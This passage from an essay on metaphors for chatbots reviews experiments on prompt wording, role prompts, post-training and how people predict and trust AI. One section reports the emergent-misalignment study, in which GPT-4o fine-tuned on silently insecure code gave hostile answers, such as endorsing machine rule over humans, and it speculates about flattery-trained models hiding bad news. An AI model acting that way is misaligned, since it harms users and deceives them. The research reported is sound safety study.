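Mollick and his colleagues at Wharton tested the effect of social pressure on models in their *Prompting Science* reports, which began in 2025. In the first, they gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 graduate-level science questions and asked each one 100 times under each wording. One wording began with "please" and another ordered the model to answer. Politeness raised accuracy on some questions and lowered it on others, with little difference overall. In a later report, they offered models tips and threatened them, and generally found no significant effect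 on difficult multiple-choice questions.

Some of the differences on single questions could be due to chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 100 attempts will differ by more than 14 percentage points about one time in 20 by chance alone, or on about ten of 198 such questions. Larger differences suggest that wording matters, and McCoy and colleagues list sensitivity to wording among the effects they expect from training on text. But nobody could tell beforehand which questions politeness would help, so the finding is of little use to someone writing a prompt.

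These null results are evidence against the idea that a chatbot has an intern's motives. It may still have an intern's inexperience, which the tests of human difficulty examined, and giving it more context may still help. The results also count against a simple version of role-play, in which a generous client brings out a more diligent character. They don't count against the autocomplete metaphor, mostly because it gives no clear prediction here. One could argue that a model should answer polite questions better because they attract better answers on the internet, but one could also argue that politeness shouldn't help with examination questions, which rarely say "please".

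Social cues might change the length of a chatbot's output as well as its accuracy. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that impolite prompts led to longer outputs. It estimates that if every prompt were impolite instead of polite, the extra tokens would add $369,000 a day in revenue. The longer outputs don't fit the intern metaphor well, because an insulted intern would be more likely to write less.

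This evidence doesn't establish how a model responds when a user objects to a correct answer. A tip or threat before the question is meant to increase the model's effort, while an objection afterwards challenges the answer itself. A model could therefore be unaffected by tips and threats but still change a correct answer when a user objects.

### Telling the model to be an expert

Many guides to prompting recommend opening with a role, such as "You are a world-class physicist." The role-player metaphor has two versions, which predict different results. In the popular version, a model that plays a physicist will know more physics. In the more careful version, which follows from Marks and colleagues' comparison with an author, a role affects which of the model's abilities appear in the text but can't add any. An expert role should change the style of an answer but leave its accuracy roughly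 the same, unless the ordinary assistant wasn't using all of the model's abilities. Playing a character less knowledgeable than the model could make the answers worse.

Another of the Wharton reports tested six models on graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. Telling a model it was an expert in the subject generally didn't improve its accuracy, with one exception among the six. Telling it that it was an expert in the wrong subject also made little difference. Giving it the role of someone who knows little, such as a toddler, often lowered its accuracy.

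The Wharton result counts against the popular version of the role-player metaphor and fits the careful version quite well, including the asymmetry between experts and toddlers. It is less clear that the careful version forecast the result, because Marks and colleagues published their comparison with an author in 2026, after the Wharton result. Before that, many people who thought of chatbots as role-players recommended expert roles. A user who took the metaphor at face value would have lost little accuracy but might have trusted the answers more.

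Giving a model a role can also fail to help it predict the person described. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, gave models the records of psychology experiments and measured how much probability they assigned to what each participant did. They then added facts about the participant, such as age, nationality, education and diagnosis, as a short interview. This barely changed the predictions, with effects from −0.02 to 0.02 on Cohen's d, a scale on which researchers usually call 0.2 small. The effect was also negligible in studies of children and adolescents, where age is known to matter.

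Binz and colleagues note that such descriptions may still make a model's answers look more human across a population. So a chatbot told to answer as a 70-year-old nurse may give answers that are plausible for a nurse, but it probably won't make the same mistakes as a particular nurse.

### The winter break hypothesis

In late 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had started leaving tasks half done. Some suggested that it had learned from its training text that people do less work in December. Chatbots often receive the current date in hidden instructions, so the model could in principle imitate that pattern when the date was in December. The idea became known as the winter break hypothesis.

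Rob Lynch, a developer, gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task repeatedly, telling it either that it was May or that it was December. Over 477 answers for each month, the average length was 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of only about 5% but highly statistically significant (p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷). This is an unusually good test of the view that a chatbot imitates people, because the prediction was stated before the experiment was run.

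Judging by the p-value, the two prompts probably led to answers of different lengths on that task, but holidays weren't necessarily the reason. Any change in a prompt can alter the output a little, and Lynch compared only two dates. If the holiday explanation were right, answers should also get shorter in August, at least when the user appears to be in France, where many people take time off that month. Testing all twelve months on many tasks would have distinguished a seasonal pattern from a chance effect of wording.

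The researcher Ian Arawjo repeated the comparison soon afterwards and found no significant difference. This doesn't quite refute Lynch's result, because a replication needs about 140 answers for each month to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Still, one positive result on one task and a failed replication give users no reason to change the date in their prompts.

People found the hypothesis plausible because it fitted both the role-player and autocomplete metaphors and gave an annoying fault a familiar human cause. But users had noticed the laziness first and looked for an explanation afterwards, and a summer holiday would have explained it just as well if they had complained in August.

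### Does post-training keep the human habits?

The winter break hypothesis also assumed that a chatbot keeps the habits of the people whose text it learned from. To examine a point relevant to this assumption, Binz and colleagues' main experiment compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with the post-trained versions of the same models. It used Psych-201, their collection of almost 26 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of experiments. The base models were better at predicting what people did in almost every case.

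The average differences were small, with a Cohen's d of 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. But the gap has been growing. In the Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models became better at predicting people. The gap was largest in experiments on reasoning and language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human biases in reasoning, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

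For the intern metaphor, this means that a more capable assistant may also be less human. That is partly good, since some of the human habits that disappear are mistakes, but it also makes typical human mistakes a slightly worse guide to what the chatbot will do. However, the study measured how well models predict people's responses, not whether models get the same problems wrong as people do. It also covered only models with public weights, so it provides no direct evidence about ChatGPT or Claude.

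Post-training can have a different effect, depending on what developers reward. Centaur, a model that researchers trained further on human responses from an earlier version of the collection, became better at predicting people in new experiments (d = 0.28).

When someone says "some of the guests left", most listeners conclude that not all of them did, although the sentence would be literally true if they had. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that the base model of OLMo-3 took "some" in this everyday sense in 75.6% of cases. After training on examples of written-out reasoning, the figure fell to 39.7%, whereas training the same base model with rewards for mathematics gave 78.2%. In one Qwen model that learned from another model's reasoning, the figure rose from 41.0% to 85.9%. An intern would probably take the everyday meaning, but whether a chatbot does can depend on a training decision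 that its users have no way of knowing about.

### Insecure code and the malicious character

The most striking evidence for role-play comes from training rather than prompts. In the insecure-code experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, published in 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, an effect the team called emergent misalignment.

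The intern metaphor does not predict this result, because a junior programmer who picked up bad security habits would write bad code but would not start recommending that machines rule over humans. The autocomplete metaphor does a little better, because insecure code and hostile remarks may appear in similar parts of the internet. The role-player metaphor explains the result most naturally, since a malicious character would be hostile on other subjects too.

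The essay on simulators and the paper by Shanahan and colleagues had both appeared by 2023, and either could have supported a prediction of this result. But when Betley's team, before publishing, asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, they rated the actual results as very surprising. The survey didn't ask them to reason from the role-player metaphor, so it doesn't test the metaphor directly, but it does suggest that the metaphor, as experts were using it at the time, had not led them to expect the result.

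Later work gave the explanation some independent support. Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside affected models that was also active on text from morally questionable characters, and they called it a toxic persona. A model became more hostile when they strengthened the pattern and less hostile when they weakened it. Training on bad advice in other fields, such as health or car maintenance, had similar effects, and training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse them.

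A defender of autocomplete could describe the same pattern as a record of which kinds of text tend to occur together. The two descriptions are hard to separate, since a character in a language model is presumably made of such regularities. But thinking in terms of a character helps researchers choose what to test next. If a developer trains a model to flatter customers, for example, researchers can check whether it also develops other traits of a flatterer, such as hiding bad news. They would have to write down that prediction before the training run, along with the traits that should stay the same, to show that the metaphor can predict results as well as explain them afterward.

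## Experiments in which people predict a chatbot's performance

Whether a metaphor helps users depends partly on what they would have predicted without it. If people already assume that a chatbot fails where a person would, telling them to picture an intern adds little, while telling them to picture an alien might correct that assumption. In several experiments, people predicted how an AI system would answer particular questions. None of the experiments gave participants a metaphor, so they can't show which one improves predictions, but they do show what mental model people use by default.

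### A single scale of ability

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people judge a chatbot much as a teacher judges a new pupil. Their ability model puts everyone who attempts a task on one scale of ability, and every task on one scale of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. A standard formula of this kind, used in school testing, is

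p = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − θ)),

where p is the chance of success, θ is ability and δ is difficulty. The ability model doesn't require this exact formula, but it does require one further property that the formula has. Failing an easy task must be stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one, and passing a hard task must be stronger evidence of high ability than passing an easy one.

For example, a teacher might think a new pupil is equally likely to be strong (θ = 2) or weak (θ = 0). A strong pupil fails an easy question (δ = −2) about 2% of the time and a weak one about 12%. If the new pupil fails the easy question, the chance that the pupil is strong drops from 50% to 13%. On a hard question (δ = 2), strong pupils fail half the time and weak ones 88%, so a failure lowers the chance only to 36%. A correct answer raises the chance to 81% on the hard question but only to 53% on the easy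 one.

This reasoning works for pupils because the teacher knows which questions pupils find hard. It can go wrong for a chatbot because of human projection, the tendency to judge how hard a task is for an AI by how hard it is for people. Dreyfuss and Raux describe the strength of this projection with a number λ between 0 and 1. The difficulty a user perceives is λ times the difficulty for people plus (1 − λ) times the real difficulty for the AI. If λ is 1, a user who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in a word will conclude that it can't do much else, because counting letters is easy for people.

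### School mathematics

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international mathematics test for schools. They measured each question's human difficulty as the percentage of online participants who got it wrong. They then gave each question once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, but it failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of human difficulty. Ranking the questions by how hard people found them would therefore have predicted its errors barely better than chance.

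Other participants then answered ten questions each and estimated the chance that ChatGPT (in one group) or a randomly chosen person (in the other) had answered correctly. They earned more for accurate estimates. Neither group knew about the other.

| | Predictions about ChatGPT | Predictions about a person |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 911 | 222 |
| Average predicted chance of success | 80% | 64% |
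| Prediction for the easiest questions | About 90% | About 85% |
| Prediction for the hardest questions | About 65% | About 30% |
| Change in prediction per point of human difficulty | −0.32 points | −0.65 points |
| Variation in predictions explained by human difficulty | 12% | 39% |

Participants were nearly right about how often ChatGPT would fail overall, but they overestimated its accuracy on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

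The slope for ChatGPT is half as steep as the slope for a person. At least part of this difference arises because people think ChatGPT is very good at mathematics, rather than because they think different questions are hard for it. The tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people had a slope of −0.35, almost the same as the slope for ChatGPT, so people seem to have pictured ChatGPT as a very good student.

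That was a reasonable guess, because the participants had not seen ChatGPT attempt any of the questions, and both METR and Zhou and colleagues found that human difficulty predicts models' failures over a wide enough range of tasks. ChatGPT's own success rate fell by about 0.1 points per point of human difficulty, with a standard error of about the same size, so the data don't rule out a weak relationship. The result shows that people rely on human difficulty even when it doesn't help them predict errors, but the measure may still be useful in other cases. The model tested also dates from 2023. A fairly small model can now solve most of the problems in a hard mathematics competition, so current models would probably make few errors on school questions.

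### What one failure does to trust

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested how people learn from a single answer. Participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT would answer a hard question correctly. They then saw whether it had got a different question right, one that was either very easy or very hard for people, and revised their estimate.

As the ability model predicts, the difficulty of that question mattered. Dreyfuss and Raux's regression implies that when ChatGPT failed an easy question, the estimate fell only about 5 points more than when it failed a hard one. When it passed a hard question, the estimate rose about 13 points more than when it passed an easy one. For predictions about a person, the differences were about 11 and 16 points. Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge that part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. Participants were always predicting performance on a hard question,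 so they may have learned more from another hard question because it was similar.

A field experiment tested a related idea on Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that the site's staff have checked, rather than writing its own, so when it fails, it gives a good answer to a different question. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might be told where in the car to install it, or might get a comparison of baby food brands. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

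Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real conversations in which users had asked the same question and received answers that other parents rated as equally useless. But those parents thought a reasonable human would be more likely to misunderstand the question in one of the two ways than in the other. The experimenters then showed 905 current or expectant parents three helpful answers followed by two useless ones. Half saw the more human-like mistakes and half the less human-like ones.

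Participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell by 80% more after the less human-like mistakes than after the more human-like ones, and their trust in it fell by 75% more. When offered a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen the less human-like mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used Dewey. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but it represents only about six people compared with 15.

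Dreyfuss and Raux think participants drew the wrong conclusion, since most of Dewey's answers are very useful and it measures similarity differently from people. But participants didn't know how Dewey worked, so they could reasonably have taken an answer about baby food as a sign of poor matching. The experiment shows that people care how human-like a mistake is, but it is weaker evidence that they are wrong to care.

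Dewey also can't invent a source, because it only repeats answers that people have checked. If users react the same way to chatbots that write their own answers, they will lose more trust after a bizarre mistake than after a plausible one, which is easier to miss. Thinking of the chatbot as an intern would reinforce that habit. Expecting alien mistakes might weaken it, but nobody told these participants what kind of mistake to expect.

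Under the ability model, people who see a chatbot beat humans at hard tasks will conclude that it has more ability and must therefore beat humans at easy tasks too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who fully projects human difficulty onto an AI will use it for everything or nothing, however much experience they gain, even if it does only some tasks better than people. The proof assumes that this person never changes their mind about which tasks are hard for the AI, which matters for a later experiment in which Dreyfuss and Raux described an AI as either human-like or a "black box".

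### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the same kind of learning over a much wider range of subjects. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to another question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections of AI tests, ranging from law and chemistry to tracking players who swap positions in a football match.

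For most random pairs of questions, participants didn't change their estimate. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, shouldn't affect anyone's view of whether the model can do arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, an early language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used mostly those pairs in the next round. After several rounds they had 18,972 judgments.

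BERT's predictions also show that people generalize in consistent ways. On 492 new pairs, it got a ranking score of 0.81 for predicting whether people would change their estimate. A formula based only on whether the model's previous answer was right scored 0.60, and one that also took into account whether the two questions came from the same task scored 0.69. GPT-4 scored 0.64, but it was given just ten examples of people's judgments, while BERT had trained on more than 18,000.

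BERT predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change expectations for a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. The ability model implies this pattern, although Vafa and colleagues warn that such readings of individual examples don't always hold.

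These habits can make a better model worse to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees the first model fail at calculus will give it only arithmetic, which it will get right. A user who sees the second succeed at multivariable calculus may give it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, it will get a third of the questions wrong.

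To look for this in real models, the researchers used BERT to estimate what people would believe about eight models after seeing one answer, then compared those beliefs with the models' actual answers. A model scored higher if people would be confident in its right answers and doubtful of its wrong ones. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. When the researchers weighted wrong answers for a cautious user, who would rely on a model only if at least 99% sure it was right, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca 7B scored highest, at 0.392.

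This reversal is weak evidence because a gap of 0.013 is small for a sample of 500 question pairs, and the beliefs were BERT's estimates, not direct reports from people. The cautious user's score also depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong, and doesn't improve when the model gets fewer wrong. GPT-4's low score therefore means that people would be slightly more confident in its wrong answers than in Alpaca's, not that they would end up with more errors. The imagined calculus case shows that a better model can do worse in use, but these scores don't show how often that happens.

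### Expecting abilities to move together

The ability model makes most sense within one subject. A manager wouldn't expect an intern who knows a lot about art to be equally good at video games. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people also expect an AI's ability to vary by subject.

In January 2023, 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an "AI system". Two-thirds of the participants then learned the real scores. The researchers chose language models that were about as accurate as the people in each subject.

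Participants who never learned the scores thought the AI had beaten them by an average of 3.0 points out of 12, compared with 0.8 for another person. Feedback reduced this difference, but after all 16 sets, participants who saw the more accurate partners still rated the AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person.

They also expected the AI's abilities to be correlated much more strongly than a person's. For example, participants with a less accurate AI partner at first underestimated it at mathematics and video games but overestimated it overall. When the feedback showed a lower total than they had expected, they lowered their estimates in all four subjects, including mathematics and video games, where the AI was already better than they thought. They eventually noticed some strengths and weaknesses, but their estimates for each subject stayed too close to the overall average.

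People expected the AI's knowledge to be more even across subjects than another person's. This differs from the intern metaphor and is nearly the opposite of the broad alien metaphor, under which doing well in one subject is only weak evidence of doing well in another. By default, people seem to judge difficulty by human standards and to believe that machines have one general intelligence.

That belief may have been less mistaken than the experiment suggests. Kelly and colleagues selected the models separately for each subject to match people's scores, so a participant's "AI system" may not have been a single system with its own pattern of abilities. Schneier and Sanders claim that real chatbots' errors are spread more evenly across topics than people's are. If they are right, people who expect even performance could predict a real chatbot's performance better than they did here. Participants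 also didn't talk with the AI, and most people had little experience with chatbots in January 2023.

### Choices that have no right answer

People may also assume that a chatbot wants what they want. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) had 300 people make nine economic choices in January 2025, such as how much of a sum to gamble or give to a stranger. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose, on average, if told to act for a human user. The researchers compared these predictions with GPT-4o's choices.

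| Problem | People's average choice | Their prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens gambled out of 100, with a 35% chance to triple the stake | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. He and colleagues scored it on a scale where 0 matches the human average and 1 matches GPT-4o's, and the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20.

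Individuals also projected their own preferences onto the AI. Someone who gave away ten tokens more than average in the second problem predicted that the AI would give away about 3.5 more. Generous participants also predicted more generosity from the AI in a problem they had never faced themselves, so they weren't just repeating an earlier answer. Participants who had used AI more didn't make more accurate predictions, and there was no sign that they projected much less.

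In September 2025, He and colleagues asked 300 new participants to predict the choices of other people instead. These participants projected their own preferences onto other people about as strongly as the earlier group had projected theirs onto the AI, but their average predictions were much more accurate. One would expect this if people use the same method for both, since the average person resembles other people more than GPT-4o does.

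This finding can be reconciled with that of Kelly and colleagues, whose participants relied less on their own scores when estimating the AI's performance than when estimating another person's. The two experiments measured different things, and people can believe that a machine knows far more than they do and still expect it to share their taste for risk.

Choices such as giving away 49 tokens have no right answer, so they can't show whether people predict a chatbot's errors. They are most relevant to the six tasks where a user leaves preferences unstated, such as the software job with loosely stated limits. A user who assumes that the chatbot would set the same limits has less reason to spell them out. In its narrower reading, the alien metaphor is a warning against this assumption, but He and colleagues didn't test whether such a warning works.

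Their theoretical model supports a conclusion similar to that of Vafa and colleagues, that improving an AI can leave its users worse off. Suppose a user loses 1 on average by making a decision without looking into it. If the user lets an AI decide, the loss is the square of the AI's error, but the user perceives only half the error. An AI that is off by 2.1 seems to be off by 1.05, for an expected loss of 1.10, so the user makes the decision alone. If the developer improves the AI until it is off by 1.9, the expected loss seems to be only 0.90. A user with little time to study the problem will now let the AI decide and actually lose 3.61.

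### Forecasting games and expert forecasts

Knowing a lot about AI might not prevent these mistakes. In August 2023 the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini published *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, a game that anyone can use to test their own predictions. It asks players how likely GPT-4 is to succeed at tasks such as solving a Wordle puzzle. Carlini wrote that many people speak confidently about what language models can and can't do, but he had the impression that most of them don't know what current models can do.

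The players' scores resemble log loss, a penalty of −ln q for a player who gave probability q to what happened. A player who always answers 50% gets 0.69 per question. One who is 99.9% sure gets 0.001 if right and 6.9 if wrong. One player of Carlini's game scored 0.001 on a question about forming words from letters and 6.908 on one about the population of a US state, so this player was apparently almost certain both times but wrong on the population question.

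The results pages also list a second score for each question. It is nearly the same for different players, so it is probably the average of everyone's scores. On seven questions, including those two, it ranges from 0.94 to 2.39. If it is the average, players would have done better on all seven by answering 50%.

Averages this high are possible even when most players guess right. If 25% of players are 99.9% sure and wrong, and the rest are equally sure and right, the average is 1.73. High averages show overconfidence, which matters to a user who has to decide whether an answer needs checking. But the players chose to take part, and Carlini invited people to send in questions that revealed surprising abilities or weaknesses, so the game may be harder than predicting GPT-4 in ordinary use. He warns that the game covers GPT-4 as it was at launch and that newer models probably behave very differently.

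Professional and expert forecasts mostly concern how fast AI will improve overall. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* reviews its author's July 2022 forecasts of the best scores any system would reach by June 2023 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The results, 69.6% and 86.4%, were both well within the range he expected. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, examined another set of AI forecasts and found that the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus had only narrowly beaten chance. Even a user with a perfect forecast of a total score, who knew that about 30% of the answers would be wrong, would not know which ones. The people predicting ChatGPT's performance in the mathematics experiment had the same problem.

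No known study from 2026 has people predict the individual errors of a current chatbot. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), the closest recent work, had language models bet on whether other models would answer questions correctly. The forecasters predicted the strongest models very well, mainly because those models got nearly everything right. On harder questions, they were mediocre at predicting the newer models but good at predicting which older ones would fail. For example, they quickly learned that Gemma 2B and Haiku were unreliable with large prime numbers and bet against them on those questions, while staying less certain about stronger models. There were few hard questions, so this result is only exploratory. Still, the forecasters used each model's record on each kind of task, which Kelly and colleagues' participants struggled to do even after 16 rounds of feedback.

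## Experiments that change how the chatbot is described

People who aren't told what kind of system a chatbot is predict its answers largely from what they know about other people. A framing experiment tests whether a description can change those predictions. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, give each group a different description of the same system, and compare what the groups believe or do. Random assignment avoids a weakness of Gentner and Gentner's first experiment, in which the students had chosen their own analogies for electricity.

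No framing experiment found so far describes a chatbot as an intern, a role-player or an alien. In one, participants learn that language models predict the next word, which is close to the autocomplete metaphor. The descriptions in the others share only a feature or two with the four metaphors.

### A person, Morgan or a black box

Dreyfuss and Raux expected that making an AI seem human would strengthen human projection and lead people to use it for everything or nothing. In August 2024 they had online participants decide who should solve a series of school mathematics problems. One group chose between a person and "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo and sample answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group chose between a person and a "black box" with no name or human features. The instructions used active verbs for Morgan and the passive voice for the black box.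 In both groups, the AI's results came from the same record of ChatGPT's answers.

People solved 78% of the 30 problems with a blue border and 23% of the 30 with a green border. The AI solved 66% of each kind. After every choice, participants saw whether their pick had solved the problem, and they earned three cents if it had. At the end, they decided who should solve ten more problems of each colour, which could earn them up to two dollars.

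The best decision was to give the easy problems to a person and the hard ones to the AI, for an expected success rate of (78 + 66)/2 = 72%.

| Final decision | Expected share right | Morgan group (59 people) | Black-box group (58 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person for easy problems, AI for hard ones | 72% | 55% | 73% |
| AI for both | 66% | 34% | 15% |
| Person for both, or AI for easy problems and person for hard ones | 50.5% or 44.5% | 11% | 12% |

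The black-box group was less likely to over-adopt the AI by using it for everything (p = 0.016). Nine people in that group did so, compared with about 20 in the comparison group. The black-box group was also more likely to choose the best split (p = 0.046).

The gain in right answers was much smaller. Using the AI for both kinds of problem leads to about one fewer right answer in the final 20. At these success rates, the black-box group's decisions would produce a share of right answers only about 0.9 percentage points higher than the Morgan group's.

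The black-box group showed no gain during the first 60 choices. It helped that they gave the AI fewer of the 30 easy problems than the other group did (9.5 on average, against 14.2), but they also gave it slightly fewer of the 30 hard ones (21.2 against 22.5), which did not help. If success rates were the same in both groups, each would have got about 38 of the 60 problems right.

### Better judgement or lower expectations

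The black box could have improved the final decisions by stopping people from assuming that an AI that beats them on hard problems must also beat them on easy ones, or simply by lowering their opinion of the AI. Over-adoption was the most tempting mistake in this experiment, so a lower opinion would have led to better decisions even if participants understood the AI no better.

Participants estimated the AI's success rate before and after the 60 choices.

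| Problems | When they estimated | Morgan group | Black-box group | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Before | 89% | 75% | 66% |
| Easy for people | After | 71% | 61% | 66% |
| Hard for people | Before | 79% | 63% | 66% |
| Hard for people | After | 70% | 65% | 66% |

On the easy problems, the Morgan group's final estimate was about five points too high and the black-box group's about five points too low, so neither was more accurate. But both groups thought that a person would solve about 70% of those problems, so the black-box group's underestimate favoured the right choice, while the Morgan group's overestimate made the two options look almost equal. This suggests that lower expectations explain at least part of the result. Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for participants' initial estimates and still found a difference of about 20 points in over-adoption. Lower expectations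 could still explain that difference, because the groups' estimates still differed when they made their final decision.

The black box may also have changed how people reasoned. In an earlier sample, participants who rated Morgan ten points higher on easy problems also tended to rate it 2.6 points higher on hard ones, even after 60 choices. For the black box, the figure was only 0.7 points. This pattern would be expected if people had stopped thinking of ability as a single scale, but the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09).

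The earlier sample also casts doubt on the improvement in decisions. In the experiment's registered plan, *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs*, Raux (2024) predicted that the black box would reduce over-adoption and make the best split more common. The sample had 150 people in the Morgan group and 159 in the black-box group, in line with the plan. Over-adoption fell, but the best split became no more common.

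Dreyfuss and Raux found that many participants had misjudged which colour was harder for people, so they recruited the smaller sample and told those participants that the blue problems were "grade school" level and the green ones "high school" level. Their explanation is reasonable, because someone who confuses the colours and gives the AI only the easy problems makes the worst possible decision. But the rise from 55% to 73% comes only from this second attempt, and a study with groups of under 60 would detect a true difference of that size only about half the time.

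### When the black box would give bad advice

The two descriptions differed in more than how human the AI seemed. In the registered plan, Raux mentions participants who might "suspect the black box to be an AI", so the instructions apparently didn't tell them it was one. ChatGPT users know that it is an AI and have usually heard a lot about it. Calling it a black box wouldn't make them forget that, so the label would probably affect them less.

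A more serious limit is that the researchers chose problems whose difficulty for people was a misleading guide to their difficulty for the AI. The AI's success rate was 66% on both kinds, and people's success rates were set to make over-adoption as likely as possible. With different problems, the same change in behaviour would do harm. Suppose the AI solved 90% of the easy problems and 50% of the hard ones. Using it for both would give 70% right answers, while using it only for the hard ones would give 64%. Many current chatbots would probably beat these participants on both kinds of problem, so a description that discouraged people from using them for everything would lead to fewer right answers.

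Raux also planned a mirror-image experiment, if time and budget allowed, in which both kinds of problem would be easier for people. The mistake would then be refusing to use the AI for either kind, and Raux predicted that the black-box description would make this mistake less common too. That result would show that the description improves people's judgement. If it only lowers their expectations and makes them more reluctant to use AI, the mistake should become more common.

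### Machines, tools and companions

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) described real language models at greater length in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They made three videos, each under five minutes, with the same narrator and similar explanations of how models learn from data. The videos differed along the lines of Dennett's three ways of explaining a system: by its mechanism, by its purpose, or by its beliefs and aims (the intentional stance).

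In the machine video, the narrator explains next-word prediction by showing how a model might finish "My favorite summer activity is going to the". In the tool video, the narrator lists uses for language models and advises people to make specific requests and ask again if they don't like the result. In the companion video, the narrator compares talking to a language model to talking to a close friend who cares about you.

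In November 2024, 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or none, then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities. Those who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, against 2.40 for the others. They gave higher ratings to both cognitive capacities, such as remembering things, and emotional ones, such as having intentions. Ratings for bodily capacities, such as feeling tired, hardly differed.

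The machine group, which learned about next-word prediction, felt more positive about language models than people who saw no video (4.98 against 4.48 out of 7) and more confident that they could get the models to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). Someone who recommends the autocomplete metaphor to reduce excessive trust might have expected the group to be more wary.

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a second study with 604 new participants to see whether the videos changed what people did. Each participant answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question came with a response of about 100 words from a fictitious system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were right, and half of the responses in both the right and wrong groups contradicted themselves. The researchers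 measured reliance by whether the participant's final answer matched Theta's.

Overall reliance was almost the same in every group: 75.8% without a video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 76.6% after the companion video. The differences were not significant (p = 0.487), although an effect of a few points is still possible.

The companion video again led people to attribute more mental capacities to language models, but they relied on Theta no more than other participants did. So the correlation that Colombatto, Birch and Fleming found between attributing knowledge to ChatGPT and accepting its advice may have another cause, such as good experiences with ChatGPT. If so, Mollick's coworker metaphor is less likely to cause overreliance than the correlation suggests. But the companion video emphasised care and understanding more than competence, so it didn't directly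 test the coworker metaphor.

### Noticing a contradiction and catching an error

Participants who watched the machine video agreed with Theta less often when it contradicted itself. They agreed with 57.1% of its contradictory responses and 87.3% of its consistent ones, compared with 62.3% and 85.2% across all groups. The gap in agreement between the two kinds of response varied significantly with the video (p = 0.012).

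The effect on each person was small. The average for all groups includes the machine group, so the other three groups must have agreed with about 64% of the contradictory responses. Each participant saw four such responses, so the machine video changed about one answer for every three or four people who watched it.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the machine description made people more sceptical. But general scepticism should also have reduced agreement with the consistent responses, which didn't happen. The machine group may instead have looked more closely for contradictions. The autocomplete metaphor gives a reason to do so, because a system that adds one word at a time could end a paragraph by contradicting its beginning.

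Noticing a contradiction doesn't always help people find the right answer. When asked whether more people have been to the surface of the Moon or the bottom of the Mariana Trench, one version of Theta correctly chose the trench but then concluded that visits to the Moon were more common. A participant who rejected Theta's answer because of the contradiction would have been wrong. In another response, Theta said that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs. A careful reader could have used those figures to correct the answer.

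If people react only to the presence of a contradiction, rejecting more answers can't raise their accuracy in this experiment. Suppose someone accepts a share *a* of the contradictory answers, whether they are right or wrong. Half of the answers are right, and rejecting a wrong one means choosing the right one, so the person's accuracy is

0.5*a* + 0.5(1 − *a*) = 0.5.

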